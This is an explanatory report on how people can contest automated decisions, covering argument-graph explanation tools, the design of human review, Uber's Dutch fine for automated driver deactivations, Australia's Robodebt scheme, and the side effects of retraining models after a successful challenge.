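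To test how ArgEval's ratings could be contested, the researchers took a version that matched 80.1% of the labels and looked at one patient for whom it had overrated two treatments. For a 60 Gy course of radiotherapy, they slightly raised the base scores of the opposing arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones, until the total fell just below 0.5. For surgery, the arguments were sound, but the software hadn't recognised that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, so the researchers clarified the descriptions of two facts it had to extract.

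These edits raised the match across all patients to 87.8%, putting about 250 more of the 3,240 scores in the right range. That is an impressive gain from correcting one case, but the edited system beat the plain language model by only about three labels. The invented patients also differed in just five ways, far fewer than real patients do, and the same rules had labelled them all, so a correction for one was likely to suit many others. The test also doesn't show how often an edit would make things worse, since the researchers reported only one set of edits and chose it themselves.

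The loan applicant would need both kinds of change. Her objection about the namesake concerns only her file, so the bank should add it only to her graph. If someone added it to the general graph without a condition, missed payments would count half as much for every customer. The hospital argument belongs in the general graph, with the condition that the payment fell due during a hospital stay. But few banks would let an applicant edit a graph that determines other people's loans. ArgEval, too, is intended for clinicians, and the patient has no part in the process.

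### Writing the norms by hand

Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate instead leaves the decision to a separate system, then cites norms for or against the result. These norms give the person something outside the model to appeal to, such as a lending rule the bank has published.

Freiesleben and colleagues' objection was about the work of specifying and ranking those norms. For the loan, someone would have to write down that missed payments count against an applicant, and what happens if she was ill, disputes the debt or has since paid it. Each exception would need a strength relative to the others. If nobody thought of hospital stays, the tool would have no norm to support her objection.

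The objection also applies to argument graphs, because choosing base scores is another way of ranking arguments. A language model reduces the work, but somebody still has to check the arguments and scores it produces, or the bank will have a complete set of norms that nobody there has agreed to.

*rAIson* (Moraitis, Spanoudakis and Kakas, 2026) describes a commercial platform that obtains the norms by questioning an expert in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a policy for salary negotiations refuses an offer close to the expected salary, but accepts it if planned raises will bring the salary well above that level within two years. The platform turns the answers into ranked arguments, much like default rules, and uses them to make decisions. It can handle several hundred rules.

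Moraitis and colleagues, whose company developed rAIson, claim that the software's reasoning has "absolute reliability". At most, this means that it applies the policy correctly. If an expert forgot to include hospital stays in the policy, the software would ignore them.

### Whether changing the graph changes the decision

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues argue in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) that explainable AI usually describes a decision after a model has made it, whereas an argument graph can be the reasoning that produces the decision. In their medical example, a system recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition. If a doctor adds that the patient has another condition that makes the drug unsafe, the system recalculates and may recommend something else.

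Editing the graph can change the decision only if the software calculates the decision from the graph. Suppose the bank keeps its original formula and uses a language model to draw the loan graph as an illustration for the refusal letter. The applicant adds her objection, and the claim in the graph rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The formula still gives her 0.46, because nobody has changed her file, and the bank still refuses her. The graph might look the same whether or not the decision depends on it, so she can't tell by looking whether editing it will have any effect.

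| System | What produces the decision | What editing the arguments does |
|---|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues' system | DF-QuAD, from a graph written by a language model | Recalculates the verdict on one claim |
| ArgEval | DF-QuAD, from a general graph fitted to the patient | Can change the scores of every patient to whom the arguments apply |
| rAIson | Ranked arguments entered by an expert | Can change later decisions under the policy |
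| Algocate | A separate decision system | Provides evidence for a challenge, but doesn't change the decision by itself |
| Graph that a language model adds to a refusal letter | The bank's formula | Nothing, unless the bank agrees to reconsider |

A deployer can show which kind of system it has by changing an argument that should affect the decision and then running the decision again. It should also save the edited graph, because a language model that generates the graph again may write different arguments and leave out the applicant's correction.

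Even when the graph produces the decision, a user can see only that an argument scored 0.9 and what effect that had, not why the language model assigned that score. A graph can also be unreadable. Yin, Potyka and colleagues point out that some neural networks can be translated into argument graphs, with each artificial neuron as an argument. Editing such a graph would change the network's output, but a loan applicant could hardly be expected to find the neuron responsible for an error in her case.

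### What people have done with the graphs

There is very little evidence about whether people can use these methods. Freedman and colleagues planned to evaluate their system with people but hadn't yet done so. Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work, and Yin, Potyka and colleagues tested their algorithm only on synthetic graphs. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* that computational argumentation is the best way to meet the demand for transparency in law, but they list testing in judicial settings as an open challenge.

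Vasileiou and colleagues ask some of the right questions for such tests: whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working without the system, and how easily people can find mistakes. They are thinking mainly of professionals, such as doctors and scientific reviewers, who know the subject and have the authority to change the result.

An applicant has neither advantage. She may recognise at once that a debt isn't hers, but she has no obvious way of knowing whether her objection deserves a score of 0.2 or 0.5. It would make more sense for the bank to ask her for the fact and the evidence, and have someone on its staff enter the argument and defend the score. She would then depend on that person's judgement, and on whether the bank lets them reach a different decision.

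## Having a person review the challenge

An applicant who finds a stranger's debt in her file, or who has a hospital letter to show, still needs a reviewer at the bank to look at it and change the result. A bank could call it human review whether the reviewer only glances at the score or calls the creditor and reads the applicant's letter. The kind she gets depends largely on choices the bank makes before her challenge arrives.

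### Starting a review

Most procedures require the decision subject to ask for a review, which excludes people who don't know they can. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published a survey in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The bank could let debt advisers ask on a customer's behalf. It could also start some reviews itself, for example whenever a score falls within 0.05 of the threshold, which would include the applicant's 0.46. Reviewers would then spend time on people who had no complaint.

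A deadline can pass before people have the information they need to challenge a decision. The bank has a month to answer a request for personal data, so if it allowed only four weeks for a challenge, the applicant's time could run out before she saw the namesake's payment. It would be fairer to count the four weeks from the day she receives her file. The bank also needs a deadline for answering the challenge, because a loan for a flat is no use once the seller has found another buyer.

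Somebody also has to bear the consequences of the decision during the review. A welfare agency can keep paying a benefit until the reviewer decides. Nobody expects a bank to lend the money while it reviews a refused loan, but it can keep the application open on the same terms. Suspending a decision carries a risk if the decision turns out to be right. A platform that lets a fraudulent driver keep working may lose money, so it might reasonably block an account at once in serious cases, provided that a person looks at the case within hours.

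### What the reviewer sees and may change

If the bank gives the reviewer only the applicant's three inputs and her score, he can rerun the formula but will find nothing wrong. To spot the namesake's payment, he needs the record behind the number, including the creditor's name and the debtor's date of birth, and whatever the applicant has written. The order may also matter, because a reviewer who reads "0.46, refuse" at the top of the page may go through the rest looking for confirmation. The bank could ask him to note his own view of the evidence before showing him the score. He still needs to see the score eventually so that he can check how the bank used it.

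The bank must also decide whether the reviewer makes the decision afresh, which lawyers call review *de novo*, or only looks for errors in the first one. If an error means a mistake in the calculation or the file, he can remove the namesake's payment but not the hospital payment, which the bank recorded correctly. A fresh decision lets him consider both, but it can lead to inconsistency, since one reviewer may excuse a payment missed in hospital and another may not. As a compromise, reviewers could establish the facts afresh and apply the bank's written policy to them, with authority to make an exception and a duty to report it to whoever maintains the policy.

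Human review helps only if the reviewer can depart from the computer's output. PPC Land reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority, in draft guidance of March 2025, said human assessors need real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when the case warrants it. The final version followed that July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the authority expects assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's inputs. A reviewer who could only re-enter the applicant's income and missed payments would not meet that expectation.

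Finally, the reviewer has to give reasons. "We have reviewed your application and our decision stands" could be sent to any rejected applicant. A useful answer covers each of the applicant's points, including what the reviewer checked and why he accepted or rejected the point. The bank should ask for this explanation whether he confirms or reverses the refusal, because if only reversals needed a written explanation, a tired reviewer could avoid writing one by confirming the refusal.

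### Detailed rules or an open standard

Lawmakers can make these choices in detail themselves or leave them to the deployer under a general standard. The GDPR mostly leaves them to the deployer. Its right to human intervention doesn't specify what the reviewer must read or whether they must decide the case from scratch.

The American Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers credit card billing errors, is far more specific. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, it may not try to collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue. If it breaks these rules, it forfeits up to $50 of the disputed amount. Neither side has to argue about what a fair procedure would be, and a regulator can check compliance from dates alone.

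Detailed rules can also favour one side. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American website that wants to avoid liability for its users' copyright infringements has to remove material promptly when a copyright holder complains. If the user objects, the website restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright holder sues. Nobody at the website has to decide who is right. The material stays down in the meantime, so the user bears the burden of waiting, which the billing rules put on the company.

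For the loan, a mixture of fixed rules and open standards seems best. Whether a debt belongs to the applicant is a question that recurs in the same form, so a fixed procedure would suit it, such as giving the bank two weeks to confirm the debt or remove it. The hospital payment needs judgement, because no list of acceptable excuses would be complete, and customers would soon learn to use the ones on it. An open standard suits it better, such as a duty to consider any circumstance that makes a missed payment a poor guide to future ones. Deadlines, access to the file and written reasons can be fixed rules in both kinds of case, since a vague standard on those points mainly lets the deployer do less.

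### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for the way it deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. This is the largest penalty so far for leaving people out of automated decisions. The authority supervises Uber because the company's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) summarises the authority's announcement. Uber's software tracked how people drove and what customers said about them. It deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it detected possible fraud, and permanently when their ratings were too low for too long. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed.

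The software could flag a driver for fraud over fairly ordinary behaviour. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two of the triggers: appearing to take an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare, or to accept a trip without intending to complete it. A driver might have an innocent explanation for either, such as a closed road, and it would have been easy to ask him.

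The case began when 171 drivers in France took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained on their behalf to CNIL, the French data protection authority, in 2020. The Swiss association PersonalData.IO helped the drivers obtain their data. In a press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026), it reports that its research found Uber deactivated people automatically, without warning or any opportunity to appeal. The association campaigns for these drivers and is preparing a claim for compensation, so it isn't a neutral witness, but the regulators' findings match the first part of its account.

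CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the Dutch authority's legal ground for treating the deactivations as automated decisions, which was the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automation. Monique Verdier, its deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

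The word "first" matters because a driver who wins his review after three weeks has still lost three weeks' income to an automated decision. Verdier's complaint therefore goes further than Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), which concludes that a company needs a person who can step in when someone feels the automation has treated them unfairly. That conclusion describes what a deployer owes when the law lets it automate a decision at all, and it fits the United Kingdom's newer, looser rules.

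### What Uber replies

Uber has appealed, disputing the facts and the size of the fine. A spokesperson told Sterling that its policies include human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute suspensions. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it didn't permanently close those accounts without a human review. The authority found that a computer sometimes permanently deactivated drivers for low ratings, but Uber says it never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

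That number is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only one year of the period and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority hasn't published a total of its own, so outsiders can't tell how many people lost work. The dispute over permanent deactivations is factual, and the appeal may settle it. The authority says Uber has since stopped the conduct.

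An earlier case shows what Uber would need to prove. Some drivers had sued the company in Amsterdam, and Uber argued that a risk team in Kraków manually investigated every case after the software signalled possible fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after an initial warning and a temporary block, and whose cases it had then decided based on that conversation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) likewise reports that the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

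The two findings concern different failures. In 2023 the court was willing to assume that people had looked at the cases, and asked what they had done. In 2026 the regulator found that nobody had looked at certain deactivations. A deployer could fix the second problem by hiring reviewers and still have the first. The Kraków team might have investigated properly, but Uber had no records to persuade the judges. A bank that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore has to log what they read, whom they contacted and what they changed.

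### Whether reviewers correct the computer

A reviewer with plenty of authority may still go along with the computer. Automation bias is psychologists' term for trusting a machine's output too much. Deployers sometimes hope that explanations will counteract it by showing people when to doubt the advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of that idea on parole decisions.

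The researchers recruited 48 non-experts in the United States, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Participants read profiles of prisoners and decided whether to grant parole. The researchers adapted the profiles from real criminal records in Broward County, Florida, and attached each criminal history to candidates of both sexes and races so that no group had a worse record. They counted a decision as correct if it denied parole to someone who had in fact reoffended or granted it to someone who hadn't.

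Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation they believed came from an AI, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart that supposedly showed how biased the AI was against one race. There was no AI; the researchers deliberately made half of the recommendations wrong and generated the charts at random.

The charts barely affected how often people followed the advice. They agreed with 58.9% of recommendations without the charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). Accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. Since exactly half of the recommendations were wrong, it's possible to work out from these averages how people did when the advice misled them:

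Accuracy when the advice is wrong = overall accuracy − agreement + 50 percentage points

Without the charts, people given wrong advice were correct about 51% of the time (59.4 − 58.9 + 50), which is close to chance. The same people were correct about 68% of the time when the advice was right and 60% of the time on their own. Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by about nine points, and right advice raised it by about eight. With the charts, they overcame wrong advice in about 53% of cases, so a bank that relied on people like these to catch its errors would miss nearly half of them.

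The study's title refers to a different result, the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black candidates and on white candidates. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points when people worked alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts as well. This drop may partly or wholly reflect the number of decisions, which also rose from one condition to the next, rather than an improvement in fairness. A single lucky guess moves a person's accuracy for one race by 25 points when there are four candidates of that race, but by only about 6 when there are sixteen. Through luck alone, someone who was right 60% of the time regardless of race would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32.

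Those figures are close to the reported ones. Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers had no significant effect. But it's hard to credit the charts with much of the improvement until somebody repeats the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition.

People were also right in a larger share of their parole denials with the charts, 63% against 45% when working alone. The 45% is puzzling because half of the candidates had reoffended, so denying parole at random would have been right half the time, and these participants were right about 60% of the time overall. The small number of decisions may have distorted this measure too. However, people found the system harder to use with the charts. On a standard usability scale, it scored 75.8 without any AI, 72.8 with recommendations and 65.2 with the charts.

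Earlier experiments give little reason to expect more from explanations. Daish and colleagues cite one by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice but not more accurate. In another, by Zhang and others, explanations had no significant effect on people's trust in the advice beyond the effect of simply stating the AI's confidence.

Participants in the parole study saw a profile and a recommendation, but nobody had told them what might be wrong. A bank's reviewer who has the applicant's letter knows which payment to check, so he has a better chance of finding that mistake, though perhaps not one that she overlooked. This suggests that the bank should work on getting her objection and evidence to him in full before it buys software that draws charts.

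### When there is no time to read the file

Careful reviewers need enough time for each challenge. Suppose the bank has three reviewers, each with 30 hours a week for files after meetings and training. A proper review takes 45 minutes: 15 to read the file and the customer's letter, 15 to check a disputed record with the creditor, and 15 to apply the policy and write the reasons. Each reviewer can therefore handle 40 challenges a week, and the three together can handle 120. If more arrive and the bank insists on clearing them all, the reviewers will have less than 45 minutes for each, on average.

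| Challenges a week | Minutes for each | What the reviewer has time for |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 45 | Reading, checking, and writing reasons |
| 180 | 30 | Reading and checking, with a standard letter |
| 360 | 15 | Reading only |
| 900 | 6 | Less than half of the file |

The review becomes a formality somewhere between 180 and 360 challenges a week. At 360, the reviewer can read the applicant's claim that a debt isn't hers but has no time to call the creditor, so he has to choose between her claim and the computer's record. Most people in his position would probably choose the record. The bank could still truthfully tell a regulator that a person had read every challenge.

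It could instead keep to 45 minutes and let people wait. With 360 challenges arriving and 120 leaving each week, the backlog grows by 240 a week. After two weeks it contains 480 cases, or four weeks' work, and the wait keeps growing.

The bank would need nine reviewers to give all 360 challenges a full review. Sorting the challenges first would reduce that number. Suppose that 240 only dispute a record and take 20 minutes each under a fixed procedure, while the other 120 need the full 45 minutes. The total is 10,200 minutes, so six reviewers would be enough. Many of those 240 disputes would never arise if customers checked their records before the bank scored them.

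A sudden rise in challenges can also be a sign of a fault in the automated system. If the bank's software has started mixing up people with the same name, hiring more reviewers to correct the files one at a time is an expensive way to deal with the problem.

### Signs of nominal review

To check whether a review is real, an auditor can start with the deployer's own records. Each sign below could have an innocent explanation, so no single one proves much.

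| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost never reverse a decision | Results for each reviewer | The deployer corrects most mistakes before sending its letters |
| They decide faster than anyone could read the file | Times at which they opened and closed each case | A colleague prepared an accurate summary |
| New documents never change a result | Cases in which people sent evidence | The documents didn't bear on the decision |
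| The same paragraph appears in every answer | Letters confirming decisions | Many people made the same complaint |
| Nobody contacts the person concerned | Call and message records | The written challenge left nothing to ask |
| Reversals need a manager's approval and confirmations don't | Software permissions and staff instructions | The rule applies only to very large sums |
| The account closes before a reviewer opens the case | Time of the decision and of the first human action | There was a real emergency |

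A low reversal rate is stronger evidence of inadequate review when reviewers also spend too little time on each file. If they reverse one refusal in a thousand and spend four minutes on files that take fifteen to read, the bank can hardly attribute the low rate to good decisions, because its reviewers didn't have time to judge them. Averages can hide this, so the auditor should look at each reviewer separately and at the busiest weeks.

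Records don't show whether a reviewer would have noticed an error if there had been one. To test this, the auditor can plant errors, as the parole study did. She takes 50 closed cases in which the bank rightly refused a loan, and changes 25 of them so that the refusal depends on a debt that clearly belongs to someone else. She then shuffles all 50 and gives them to a reviewer as a test. If he reverses 20 of the altered cases and 2 of the others, he is finding the errors. Another reviewer might reverse 5 of each. His reversal rate of 20% would look reasonable in an annual report, but he'd be just as likely to overturn a sound refusal as a mistaken one.

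## Correcting the rule and the other decisions it produced

Suppose the reviewer calls the creditor, learns that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, and approves the applicant's loan. If the bank's software matches debts to customers by name alone, other people have probably lost loans in the same way, and most of them won't complain because they don't know about the error. One successful challenge may therefore be the bank's first sign of a fault that affects many customers.

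### What should follow a successful challenge

The table lists what the bank should do, in order, if it accepts both of the applicant's objections.

| Step | Namesake's payment | Payment missed in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the decision and repair its effects | Grant the loan on the original terms and cover costs that the refusal caused | The same |
| Correct the data at source | Move the payment to the right file and tell whoever supplied or received the wrong record | Keep the payment on file and add the reason for it |
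| Find everyone decided on the same fault | Search for debts matched by name alone | Ask customers, since the bank has no record of hospital stays |
| Change the rule, threshold or model | Require a matching date of birth; leave the lending formula alone | Stop counting payments missed during a hospital stay |
| Test the change on past cases | Check a sample of the debts that the new matching rule would move | See whose result changes, and how similar customers repaid |
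| Tell those affected | Write to everyone whose file was wrong | Write to refused customers who might benefit, and publish the new policy |

If the bank edits only its own copy of the record, the next credit bureau update may put the stranger's debt back. The bank should also stop refusing people because of name-only matches while it searches.

The search will also find people who gained from the error. When the missed payment is added to the file of the customer who missed it, his score falls by 0.05. If he got a loan with a score of 0.52, he would now score 0.47. The bank should leave his loan unchanged, because it made the mistake and he has relied on the result.

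For the hospital policy, the bank can narrow down whom to ask. Excusing one missed payment adds 0.05 to an applicant's score, so it can change the result only for refused applicants who scored above 0.45 and had a missed payment on file. Testing the policy is harder because the bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has to look at customers who got loans despite missing a payment while in hospital.

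### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of a deployer losing one challenge after another and never getting past the first step. From 2015 the government used the scheme to reclaim supposed social security overpayments. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, later investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview of the commission's findings.

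By law, a person's benefit depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight. The scheme instead used income averaging. It divided the total her employer had reported to the tax office evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as her income for each one.

Suppose a student's benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. (These rates are invented, and all sums are in Australian dollars.) For 13 fortnights of the year she earns $1,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. For the other 13 she has no work, declares no income and correctly receives 13 × $600 = $7,800.

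Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 a fortnight. That income would have reduced her benefit by 0.5 × ($500 − $150) = $175. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × $175 = $2,275, which a 10% penalty raises to $2,502.50, even though she owes nothing. Real students were especially likely to have this problem because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as an expert who reported to the commission notes on Austaxpolicy.

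The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but it used to treat a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from just three tax years. It also reversed the burden of proof, so a recipient had a debt unless she disproved the averaged figure.

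Many people couldn't disprove it. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters, and it sent some letters to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some of them confirmed the annual total, which was correct, but the department hadn't warned them that it would average that figure.

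The central calculation was a division that the student could check on her phone, so the failure can't be blamed on an opaque model. In GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel attributes it to human decisions that automation applied at scale. That seems right, since the government's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

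### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

Recipients could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and they often won. According to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the use of averaging to prove a debt. In about 114 others, it accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney held that averaging tax data could not establish a debt in law.

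The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge Carney's decision. The department accepted the result in that case, didn't mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, and went on averaging. It reasoned that not every tribunal member had rejected the method.

The department could do this because the first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions. A recipient preparing her own case could not have known that hundreds of people had already won on the same point. If the department had appealed, the case would have gone to the second tier, which usually published, and a loss there could have ended the whole scheme instead of cancelling a single debt. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

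The judge who approved the first compensation settlement in 2021 thought the government could have prevented much of the hardship. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes his view that the government should have heeded the tribunal's decisions or, if it disagreed, appealed so that a court could settle the question.

### What stopped the scheme, and what it cost

Proceedings in open court ended the Robodebt scheme after private hearings had failed to do so. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a later government attributes the scheme's end to the Federal Court's finding in late 2019 that it was unlawful. Recipients also started a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position, on 19 November 2019. Kyrou dates the scheme's final termination to June 2020.

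The sums below come from Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest settlement.

| Item | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed | At least $1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
| Money collected on those debts | About $751 million | About 381,000 |
| 2021 settlement | About $112 million | People who had paid averaged debts |
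| 2026 settlement, in addition | Up to $548.5 million | About 116,000 registered by March 2026 |

The government has also refunded or cancelled the debts, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The first settlement paid people interest as well, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The second settlement came about because the Royal Commission uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had not seen in 2021. These supported a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two recipients sought to appeal against the first settlement in 2024, and the parties reached the new one in 2025.

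The Robodebt settlement sets aside $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for administration and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. A person whose debt rested wholly on income averaging, and who paid any of it, can take $1,750 without proving a loss. Others can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead choose an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death.

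Services Australia expects the fixed payments to run until March 2027 and the individually assessed ones to begin in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme started. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

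### Bringing the challenge together

The class action challenged the method itself and won money for people who had never complained, which the individual rulings couldn't do. But a collective case can settle too early, as this one did in 2021, when the claimants lacked evidence that later proved to be worth several times the settlement. The company that funded the later litigation will also receive $35 million out of the compensation.

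The new settlement also reaches far fewer people than the scheme did. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned recipients that they would get nothing unless they registered. About 116,000 registered by the March 2026 deadline, roughly a quarter of those who had received unlawful debts. (The New Daily's figure of 125,000 may include late registrations.) One objector pointed out that the first settlement hadn't required registration and vulnerable people were unlikely to realise that this one did.

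Paying everyone automatically would have required a larger fund. Paying $1,750 to each of the 381,000 people who had money taken from them would come to about $667 million, although not all of them would qualify for that amount. Any compensation left over goes back to the government. A deployer that knows whom it has harmed should pay them without waiting for an application, and require one only for losses its records don't show.

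### Publishing rulings and reopening decisions

Australia has since replaced the tribunal, partly because of Robodebt. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for policy or administration. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and can refer an important case to a senior panel. Most members must consider the panel's guidance in similar cases. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing.

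Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal when he described these changes, believed they would have led it to act against Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest. He also recognised that the department could have got around them by offering to settle the case chosen for the panel. Even a guidance decision applies only to later cases, so people who had already paid would still have had to bring their own challenges.

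A duty to reopen past decisions would close that gap. Whenever an agency lost a case on a ground that applied to other people, it would have to appeal or find those people and decide their cases again. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) doesn't go that far. Its 57 recommendations include systems for identifying significant rulings and a policy of not pursuing a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows the agency to pursue it.

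One objection is that decisions have to become final at some point, because people plan around them, witnesses forget and organisations delete records. Courts take finality seriously. Beach set aside the orders behind the 2021 settlement because both sides agreed and nobody else stood to lose, and the government promised not to reclaim the $112 million. That suggests a sensible limit would be to reopen decisions only in favour of the people they harmed. The customer with the 0.52 score would keep his loan, and a bank could hardly oppose a correction by claiming that it had relied on its own error.

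Finality is a better argument against reopening decisions when the bank has changed its policy than when it has corrected an error. The namesake refusals were wrong by the bank's own standards on the day it made them. The hospital refusals followed a policy that the bank has since improved, so it might reasonably review only a year or two of them.

The other objection is cost. The $60 million limit for administering the Robodebt settlement is about 13% of the compensation, and some recipients called it excessive. Much of the work is assessing, case by case, harm that people suffered years ago. An earlier correction would have been cheaper, since every month of averaging added more people to find and compensate. The bank's search for name-only matches would cost very little by comparison.

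### When the fault is in a trained model

With a written rule, the bank can work out in advance whom a change will affect. If it stops counting payments missed in hospital without changing its formula, each excused payment raises a person's score by 0.05, and everyone else's score stays the same. Adding a ranked rule or editing a general argument graph can affect more cases than intended, but a person can at least read what changed.

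Suppose the bank instead removes the excused missed payments from its past records and retrains its model. The remaining missed payments may predict default more strongly, so their weight changes from −0.05 to −0.07. A customer who earns €2,400 a month, has one missed payment and has spent a year in his job used to score 0.30 + 0.24 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.51. He now scores 0.49, and the bank refuses him, though he was never in hospital and nobody challenged his result.

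The correction could even fail the people it was meant to help. Someone with the applicant's income and time in her job who really did miss two payments, one because of a hospital stay, would score 0.51 under the changed rule but 0.30 + 0.22 − 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.49 under the retrained formula.

Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, measured a similar effect in emergency medicine. They simulated adding laboratory results, which only some patients had, to a model that predicts which patients will need admission to hospital. Each version of the model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk. Among patients who needed admission but had no laboratory results, the updated model flagged 4.2%, while a model retrained on the old inputs flagged 18.8%. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

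Overall, the updated model found more of the patients who needed admission, so its average performance would have looked better. The patients it missed had no new measurements that could justify a lower rank, but they lost their places on the list to patients whose scores had risen. A bank with a fixed amount to lend could displace customers in the same way if it added an input for hospital stays. The study concerned new data rather than a successful complaint, so it doesn't show how often corrections made after successful complaints go wrong.

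Another recent study also found harm that the average results didn't show. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) tested a common way to make models fairer, which is to give some training records more influence than others. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in all six types of model tested. But where a minority group had the higher baseline rate, the share of its positive cases that the models missed rose by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

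If the bank trained its model on files that contained strangers' debts, those debts influenced the model's weights, and correcting the data at source should eventually include retraining without them. For a large model, engineers may prefer "machine unlearning", which adjusts the existing model to remove a record's influence. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows mathematically, for simple models, that such shortcuts can worsen predictions about similar records when full retraining would have preserved those predictions.

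Retraining can also invalidate advice that people have already acted on. An applicant who gets a raise because the bank told her she needed one may find that it is no longer enough because the bank has since changed its model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) points out that the advice can contribute to this, because the data shift when many people follow it and the deployer then refits the model.

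### Testing a retrained model

Before the bank uses a retrained model, it should run the old and new versions on the same past applications and list everyone whose result changes. Suppose that, out of 10,000 applications, 120 go from refusal to approval and 80 from approval to refusal. A reviewer should read the 80 new refusals. Some may correct the old model's mistakes, but others may be what *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls negative flips, in which the old model was right and the new one is wrong.

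The number of results that change also helps in judging a correction. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) compared six methods for making a student early-warning system fairer without retraining it, using 42,138 predictions. One method changed about a third of the predictions, and three changed none for at least one of the characteristics they were meant to address. The bank's correction has probably missed the fault if it changes nobody's result, and has gone far beyond what the complaint required if it changes a third of them.

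Because of predictive multiplicity, some results could change even if the bank only retrained the same model. The bank should therefore retrain several times and measure how often the resulting models disagree about each person, as *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) proposes. If many of those models would have approved an applicant, the bank shouldn't treat a new refusal as a considered correction.

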